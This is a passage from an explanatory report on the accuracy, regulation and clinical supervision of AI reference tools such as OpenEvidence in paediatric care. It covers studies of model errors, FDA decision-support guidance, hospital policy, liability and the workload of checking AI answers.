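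When results appear, they may not carry over directly to OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Doctors who see five suggestions side by side can notice that the tools disagree, which may make them more careful than a single confident answer would. The doctors in the study also worked on written cases, without a sick child or parent present.

### Drafting advice for other doctors

Electronic consultations are a harder test than dosing questions, because the specialist has to recommend a whole plan. *Clinical Accuracy and Safety of a Locally Hosted Large Language Model* (Knights, Umer and colleagues, 2026) used 50 real consultations about children. Qwen3-30B, an open-source model running on the hospital's own computers, drafted a reply to each one. Paediatric subspecialists then rated both the drafts and human specialists' replies, without knowing which was which.

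They considered 98% of the human replies reasonable medical advice, but only 60% of the AI drafts. The drafts had several kinds of fault, and some had more than one:

| Fault | Share of AI drafts |
|---|---|
| Incorrect details | 58% |
| False statements | 39% |
| Potentially harmful omissions | 30% |

The preprint's abstract breaks down the overall rating by specialty, but not the individual faults. Raters considered 90% of the neurology drafts reasonable, compared with 40% to 60% in infectious disease and endocrinology. The study had only 50 cases across all specialties, so the ranking may change in a larger one. The lower scores are consistent with what makes treating children difficult, since infections and hormone disorders often require doses and test results that depend on age.

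General paediatric doctors, who would receive such advice, viewed the drafts more favourably. In 20 case ratings, they found the drafts understandable and were comfortable acting on them 80% of the time.

Generalists were comfortable acting on 16 of these 20 drafts. If the 20 were of the same quality as the full set, specialists would have called eight of them unreasonable. Even if all four drafts the generalists rejected were among those eight, they would still have been willing to act on the other four. If their comfort had nothing to do with quality, the expected number would be 0.8 × 8, or about six. The true figure is uncertain because the sample is so small, and the 20 drafts may have been better or worse than average.

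Generalists ask for a consultation because they don't know the answer, so it isn't surprising that they missed mistakes a specialist could see. Similarly, in the experiments on automation bias, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often.

The specialists still judged 70% of the drafts safe and potentially useful as a starting point under their oversight. Using drafts this way is reasonable if correcting one takes less time than writing a reply, but the abstract reports no times. Knights and colleagues conclude that the model makes too many errors to be used on its own. That conclusion applies to Qwen3-30B, which is small compared with the best commercial models. The study did not test any reference tool and has not yet been peer reviewed.

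### OpenEvidence in six countries

*Promise or Precaution*, published in October 2026, is the only study to compare OpenEvidence's advice across several countries, and it also included children. Researchers recruited 12 clinicians, but the one in India could not get access to OpenEvidence. The other 11 worked in Taiwan (four), the United States (three), and Canada, Kenya, Oman and Uruguay (one each). They ran their searches in June and July 2025 and produced 80 ratings, 21 of them from the United States.

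Five of the ten invented patients were under 18, including a ten-month-old with diarrhoea and a ten-year-old with a sore throat. The adults had conditions such as chest pain and high blood pressure. Clinicians rated only cases within their own field, using a five-point scale. The share rated accurate or nearly so was 88% overall, but the paper gives no separate figure for the paediatric cases, where it could be lower or higher.

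The evidence cited hardly changed with the location given in the query. Most of the references came from the United States, and none came from the Global South. When a doctor in Canada asked about a suspected heart attack, OpenEvidence did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines. However, American users got detailed plans, while users elsewhere often got very basic ones.

In the most serious omission, OpenEvidence didn't suggest malaria for a feverish child in Kenya. The study's only case of this kind is an eight-year-old with sudden high fever, severe headache, pain behind the eyes, aching joints and a rash of tiny bleeds under the skin. These symptoms closely match dengue, so a tool could easily settle on that diagnosis. But malaria can also start with fever, headache and aches, and it can kill a child within days if untreated. A quick blood test can detect it if the doctor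 thinks to order one. Checking the citations would not have revealed the omission.

The researchers suggest that retrieval should account for how common a disease is in the user's region, as well as how much has been published about it. This seems sensible, although the tool would need reliable local data on disease. Until then, a doctor can ask directly which infections are common in her area, though doctors who already know to ask about malaria need the reminder less.

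The comparison between countries warrants caution. The raters were the paper's authors and had written the questions. Only three people rated the American searches and one rated those from Kenya, so a low score could reflect a strict rater rather than a poor answer. Nobody repeated a search within the same country, and OpenEvidence's answers can change from day to day. The statistics are also inconsistent in places. For the difference in overall value between American and other searches, the P value is 0.02 in the text and 0.001 in the table. The researchers call the results exploratory.

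The omission of malaria is more convincing than the average ratings, because anyone can see that malaria belongs on the list. But one omission in a 2025 search isn't enough to estimate how often OpenEvidence misses regional diseases today.

### The American Academy of Pediatrics agreement

OpenEvidence has since gained more paediatric sources through its agreement with the AAP. AAP (2026) announced on 15 July that answers will draw on the journals *Pediatrics*, *Hospital Pediatrics* and *Pediatrics in Review*, and the books *Pediatric Dermatology* and *Bright Futures* (a guide to routine check-ups), as well as the *Red Book*.

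An AI reference tool may find mostly adult research, which is a weakness when the patient is a child. Access to the American Academy of Pediatrics' material gives it a better chance of finding the right guidance, particularly on infections and preventive care.

Better sources won't fix every mistake. The software can still confuse a daily dose with a single one, assume the wrong age because the doctor didn't enter it, or give a different dose when someone repeats the question. AAP guidance can't make up for a lack of studies of a drug in children, and it is written for the United States. A doctor in Kenya needs advice that fits local infections and the Kenyan vaccine schedule, so adding more American material could make the answers less suitable for her.

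It is also slightly unclear who benefits. The announcement addresses all clinicians who care for children, but promises links in answers to "pediatrician inquiries". This may be loose wording. If family and emergency doctors don't get the same links, many of the people who treat children will not have them.

Mondira Ray, a paediatrician and senior vice president at OpenEvidence, says in the announcement that the AAP "defines the standard of care" in paediatrics. Neither she nor the AAP gives accuracy figures, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of OpenEvidence's paediatric answers before and after the change. The dialysis and six-country studies both used versions from mid-2025, so they can't show whether the agreement has helped.

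Repeating those studies now would not settle the question either, because OpenEvidence introduced new models in September 2026, which could explain any improvement. The company could run a better test by giving one model the same paediatric questions with and without the AAP material. Paediatricians who didn't know which answers used the material could then check each one for the right drug, dose and follow-up. Some questions should leave out the child's weight or age, to test whether the tool asks for it before recommending a dose.

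## What supervision is required, and can doctors provide it?

US device law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the software is meant to let a health professional review the basis of its advice. The law doesn't require doctors to check that advice. Most doctors probably ask AI tools few enough questions today that they can check the answers that matter. They can't do this in an emergency, and they couldn't keep up if software advised them on every patient.

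### The US legal test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

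| Condition | Example that fits | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | A single potassium result | A CT scan, a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Symptoms, test results, guidelines, peer-reviewed studies | Genetic data with no established relevance to the question |
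| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options for a doctor or nurse | Advice to a patient or parent |
| It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on it | Advice drawn from a named guideline, with time to read it | A sepsis alarm |

The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It replaced guidance from 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 guidance had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, calls the changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The guidance isn't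 binding, and the statute has not changed.

The FDA still counts software as a device if it gives a single specific recommendation where the agency would expect a list of options. But the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change matters for tools that answer in prose, which could otherwise have faced enforcement for giving the only good answer to a question.

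The condition on independent review concerns what the maker intends the software to do. A product can meet it even if most doctors never open a source, because the legal test is whether they could. A doctor can therefore substitute a tool's advice for her own judgement even though the tool is lawfully exempt from regulation on the grounds that she can review that advice.

### What counts as being able to review the basis

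The FDA recommends that makers identify the software's intended users and patients, the information it needs, and the sources and methods behind its advice. It also recommends that the output point out missing information, and that makers describe how they tested the software so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her patients. If a maker had tested its software mainly on questions about adults, it would need to disclose that for a paediatrician to make this judgement.

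At a town hall for industry in March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a function based on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

Two examples in the guidance come close to describing an AI clinical reference tool. In both, software searches a database of clinical studies and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments. The cancer version is not regulated as a device because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression version is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

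On this reading, a list of links may not be enough. OpenEvidence's answers averaged 33 citations in the study by Lotan and colleagues, and some of the cited papers may be behind a paywall. The FDA advises makers to avoid information overload by putting the information most important to the decision first. OpenEvidence's evidence grades could help doctors judge the strength of the studies, but the tool doesn't always point out missing information, as in the microhaemorrhage case. The guidance names no commercial product, so it doesn't settle whether OpenEvidence or its competitors meet the condition, though they are much closer to doing so than a model that gives no sources.

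The agency also says that makers may need to test whether users can review the basis. Deoras said the FDA has no specific recommendations on what such a test should involve. A simple test would give doctors answers containing a known mistake, along with the normal links, and count how many doctors find it in the time they would have in clinic.

### A dose check and a deteriorating infant

Suppose a doctor asks whether 540 mg of amoxicillin twice a day is right for a two-year-old who weighs 12 kg and has an ear infection. The weight is a single measurement, the dose comes from a published guideline, and the question is from a professional and isn't urgent. If the tool shows the dose per kilogram, the arithmetic and a link to the dosing table, she can check all three in a few minutes. The function would therefore probably not count as a device. If the tool answered the child's mother instead,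 the function would count as a device, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

It is less clear whether software that recommends off-label doses is regulated. One of the FDA's examples of unregulated software recommends how to use a drug in line with its approved label, but paediatricians often have to go beyond the label. Another matches a patient with current practice guidelines for common illnesses, which should cover the American Academy of Pediatrics' dosing table. It is harder to say whether a newborn's dose worked out from adult studies would qualify, and doctors most need to see how the tool got its answer in such cases.

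Suppose an eight-month-old on a hospital ward is breathing faster each hour, his heart rate is rising and he has become drowsy. Software that read these measurements from his record and warned the doctor would be a device. The FDA gives a very similar example, an alert based on hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, and finds that it fails all four conditions.

The doctor might instead type in one set of vital signs and ask what could be wrong. The FDA generally doesn't treat isolated measurements as a pattern, and it accepts a list of possible causes as a kind of recommendation. But it holds that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the condition on independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for that review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias.

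Deoras said that software isn't necessarily a device just because doctors use it in acute care or it predicts harm within 24 hours. A question about the same infant's vaccinations after he recovers would involve no time pressure.

An AI clinical reference tool accepts both questions in the same box, but the FDA judges each software function by its intended use. AMBOSS advises doctors against using its AI Mode in urgent situations. This helps define the product's intended use but doesn't prevent doctors from entering urgent questions. The FDA also counts any picture analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it wasn't taken for that purpose, so a function that diagnoses a child's rash from a parent's phone picture would be a device.

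Regulating a function as a device doesn't ban it, but the maker may need FDA clearance or approval, with evidence that the function is safe and effective. The device definition also doesn't forbid a doctor from asking an unregulated tool about a collapsing infant, though the FDA doubts that she can supervise the tool in that situation.

### New rules under discussion

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It would rank their risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts and one for how severe the harm from a wrong output could be, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. A risk score for a future heart attack would rank lower than an instruction to go to an emergency department.

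In the paper, the FDA also asks whether risk is different when a generalist uses the software instead of a specialist. This matters for reference tools because doctors often ask OpenEvidence about fields outside their own. The agency is also concerned that a conversation can become more directive as it goes on. A doctor might first ask what causes low potassium and, four questions later, get a dose and an infusion rate.

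The FDA is considering evaluating these products through a process modelled on how doctors earn their credentials. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The first benchmarks a product's knowledge, safety, communication and how well its performance carries over to new situations. The second seeks to confirm this performance in real or realistic conditions, which could involve anything from a test on old patient records to a prospective study. One intermediate option is shadow deployment, in which the software normally runs alongside ordinary care without influencing it.

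This approach is attractive because nobody can test every question a doctor might type. But a doctor who passes her exams then spends years under supervision, and her colleagues get to know her weaknesses, whereas software can change overnight. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would work only if hospitals noticed and reported errors, and omissions are easy to miss.

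None of this is law yet. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news site STAT that the goal is formal guidance on generative AI in general and on particular topics. Comments closed on 19 October. The paper concerns devices, so a reference tool that meets the four conditions for exemption would not be subject to any rules that apply only to devices.

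### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that only searches a library of general medical information can fall outside the regulation, but the maker of a tool that advises on a particular patient would find it harder to argue that the tool does.

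The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. OpenEvidence cited the Act when it left the EU and the UK, although the Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. British device rules, which are based on older EU law, also cover software with a medical purpose.

### What hospitals do

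Hospitals can set stricter rules than the law does. Mount Sinai has built OpenEvidence into its patient records, while MaineHealth, a health system in northern New England, advises clinicians not to enter identifiable data.

Integration could make supervision easier. If the software takes the child's weight and age from the record, a doctor can't forget to type them. The hospital can also log what she asked and whether she opened a source, which it can't do when she uses her own phone. But the recorded weight may be out of date, and the doctor may not think to check a number she didn't enter. If the integrated tool started analysing hourly readings from a monitor, it could also count as a medical device under the FDA's test.

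MaineHealth's advice protects privacy, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks the tool's answer. Doctors also have to apply the advice carefully with children. They can leave out a baby's name, record number and date of birth and still enter that he is seven weeks old and weighs 4.2 kg. If they also leave out his age and weight, the tool has too little information to recommend a safe dose.

A useful hospital policy would also tell doctors which answers they must verify before acting and which they shouldn't seek from the tool at all. Trainees need a stricter rule, because they are less likely to notice an omission. The Cambridge Health Alliance study requires its residents to do a second look-up in a standard reference, which is a workable model. For children, the policy could require the doctor to enter age and weight and to confirm any dose in a paediatric source or with a pharmacist.

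Before adopting a tool, hospitals need better evidence than whether doctors like it. Ben Shitrit and colleagues concluded that satisfaction may not be a reliable way to validate decision support. The physicians in their study were unsure whether the tools saved time, and gave the AI answers a median of 3 out of 5 on that point.

### Who is liable, and whether patients know

In a US malpractice case, the main question is usually whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably careful colleague would have given. Following a tool's advice is therefore no defence in itself, and ignoring it isn't automatically negligent. A doctor who prescribed 1,080 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for the 12 kg child would find it hard to blame the software, because she could have seen from a dosing table that the dose was twice what it should have been. If she ignored a correct suggestion to test a feverish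 child for malaria, the claim would be that she missed malaria, but the saved answer could be damaging evidence that she had been warned.

The makers' terms put the responsibility on the doctor, but provider groups want the FDA to put more of it on the companies. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers should answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an interest in reducing their members' liability, but their argument is sound for mistakes that only the developer can find. A developer can run thousands of test questions to measure how often its tool misreads a trial, which no single doctor can do.

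Responsibility for a mistake could reasonably fall on whoever can prevent it. The company would answer for a tool that misquotes a guideline, and the doctor for entering the wrong weight. Omissions fall in between, because the company can measure how often its tool's answers leave out important steps, but only the doctor knows the patient well enough to notice some of them. The American Medical Association similarly holds in its AI policy that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm.

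*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device firms sent the FDA hundreds of comments. These will probably not produce an agreed answer soon. The American Academy of Pediatrics supplies much of OpenEvidence's paediatric material, but that agreement doesn't establish how much checking an answer needs from paediatricians. The Academy could use its influence as a supplier to ask for published accuracy figures on children.

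Patients often won't know that their doctor consulted an AI. A California law requires clinics to disclose when generative AI has written a message about a patient's clinical information, but exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The law doesn't cover a doctor who reads an answer from OpenEvidence and then explains the plan in her own words, but Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

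Doctors can fairly argue that they have never had to disclose looking something up, and that no parent expects to hear which textbook a paediatrician opened, but this argument is weaker if the tool settled the decision. Parents may also be able to help check the tool's answer. If a doctor mentions that the software assumed the child had no allergies, the child's mother can correct this immediately if it is wrong.

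### Can doctors review every answer?

The argument for review by a doctor is that she has information the software lacks. She can examine the child, ask another question and notice that the answer doesn't fit. She is also the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the NOHARM study, physicians thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that developers can rely on this safeguard as heavily as they do. They point out that models can't reliably indicate when an answer is uncertain, yet developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Time pressure and mental load undermine the review, and a trusted but incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. They argue that as AI produces more recommendations, continuous case-by-case oversight is "neither scalable nor cognitively sustainable".

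How far this applies to reference tools depends on the number of answers. Physicians on OpenEvidence average 37.1 queries a month. If a doctor spent six minutes checking the two most important claims in each answer, that would take

37.1 × 6 minutes ≈ 223 minutes, or 3.7 hours a month

That is about 2.5% of the 150 hours a month that a typical physician spends on patient care. This is a meaningful amount of time, but not an impossible one to find, and many questions need less checking. However, the six minutes may fall in the middle of a 15-minute appointment, a practical difficulty that the monthly average doesn't show.

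If software commented on every visit without being asked, as in the Nairobi clinics, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day and spent six minutes checking the advice on each would need two extra hours a day. Wu and colleagues' argument is strongest for this kind of system. For a tool that answers one or two questions a day, the evidence better supports the narrower claim that doctors often don't check its answers than the claim that they couldn't.

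Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards a model in which clinicians audit the AI's work instead of approving each output. Audits have their own weakness, because a sample can miss rare but severe errors. Suppose one answer in 500 contains a dangerous mistake and a hospital reviews 100 answers chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of these mistakes is

(1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

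The hospital would need to review about 1,500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such mistake. At six minutes each, that would take 150 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat the review whenever the company changed the model. The reviewers would also have to recognise the mistake, so an audit can show that a tool is bad much more easily than it can show that a tool is safe.

### Review by a second AI

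A second AI could take over some of the checking. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements on NOHARM with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In self-review, a model revised its own answer. In a chain, another model revised the first one's answer. In an ensemble, several models answered separately and one combined the answers. Each reviewer saw the whole case and everything the earlier models had written.

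The gains from review depended on a strong model going last, and a poorly chosen combination of models could make the advice worse. This is plausible because a weak reviewer can delete a good recommendation as easily as it can add a missing one.

Models also did better when they reviewed the work of another company's model than when they reviewed their own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the benchmark's harm-weighted score. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. The benefit was modest, and the choice of final reviewer mattered more.

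The experiment measured the quality of written plans, and no patient received care based on them. It tested only general-purpose models, so it is unknown whether a second AI would improve OpenEvidence's answers, which already did well on this benchmark. A second AI that adds missing steps can also make a plan longer, and doctors in the randomised study already left out many of the AI's good suggestions.

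Doctors may also check less once they know that a second system has approved the answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a serious omission, and a doctor catches 30 and misses 70. Now suppose a strong AI reviewer repairs 50 of the 100 before she sees them.

| | Omissions left for the doctor | Missed if she still catches 30% | Missed if she stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 100 | 70 | 100 |
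| Strong reviewer | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Weak reviewer | 80 | 56 | 80 |

These numbers are invented. With the strong reviewer, patients are better off even if the doctor stops checking, because 50 missed omissions are fewer than the original 70. With the weak reviewer, they are better off only if she keeps checking. A hospital would therefore need to know how good the reviewer is before it let doctors check less.

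A second AI also can't catch an input error if neither system has the correct information. Suppose the doctor types 21 kg instead of 12 kg for the child with the ear infection. Both systems would calculate 945 mg of amoxicillin twice a day instead of 540 mg, so the second wouldn't flag a mistake. A check against the maximum dose wouldn't reveal it either, because 945 mg is below the 1,000 mg limit that some hospitals use. A doctor looking at a small two-year-old has a good chance of noticing that 21 kg is wrong.

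That suggests a way to divide the work. Software can compare an answer with its sources, look for missing steps and repeat the arithmetic, while the doctor concentrates on whether the information about the patient is right, whether the advice fits what she sees, and whether the family can follow the plan. When the two systems disagree, she would still have to decide what to do, but she would know that the question deserves more of her time.

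### Matching the check to the risk

Doctors already check some things more carefully than others, and the same approach works for AI reference tools. The FDA's two scales are a reasonable start, but for these tools the doctor's knowledge of the subject and the time available matter as much as the severity of a mistake.

| Question | Likely mistake | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| A definition or background fact that won't change treatment | Outdated or imprecise wording | Read the answer critically |
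| A common drug dose for a child | Daily dose read as a single dose; wrong age or weight | Open the dosing table, redo the arithmetic and confirm the weight |
| A plan for an unfamiliar condition | Missing test, referral or follow-up | Write a provisional plan first, read the guideline and ask a colleague if unsure |
| A rare or high-risk drug, or a newborn | A regimen that doesn't fit the patient | Consult a pharmacist or specialist before giving it |
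| A rapidly deteriorating infant | Any of these, with no time to find it | Call for senior help and follow the hospital's emergency protocol; use the tool afterwards, if at all |

NOHARM's harm weights give a rough idea of what this approach could gain. If errors are equally common and easy to find in all answers, an hour spent checking answers that could cause severe harm prevents 24 times as much weighted harm as an hour spent checking answers that could cause only mild harm. Even a much smaller ratio would justify concentrating checks on dangerous decisions.

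The main weakness is that a doctor has to recognise the risk before she reads the answer. "What causes fever with a rash and aching joints?" looks like a background question, but if the child is in Kenya, he could die if the answer omits malaria. Hospitals can reduce this risk by deciding in advance that any question about a newborn, a high-risk drug or a child who is getting worse requires the stronger check, however simple it seems. A resident who can't tell which check a question needs should use the stronger one and speak to a senior doctor before acting on the answer.
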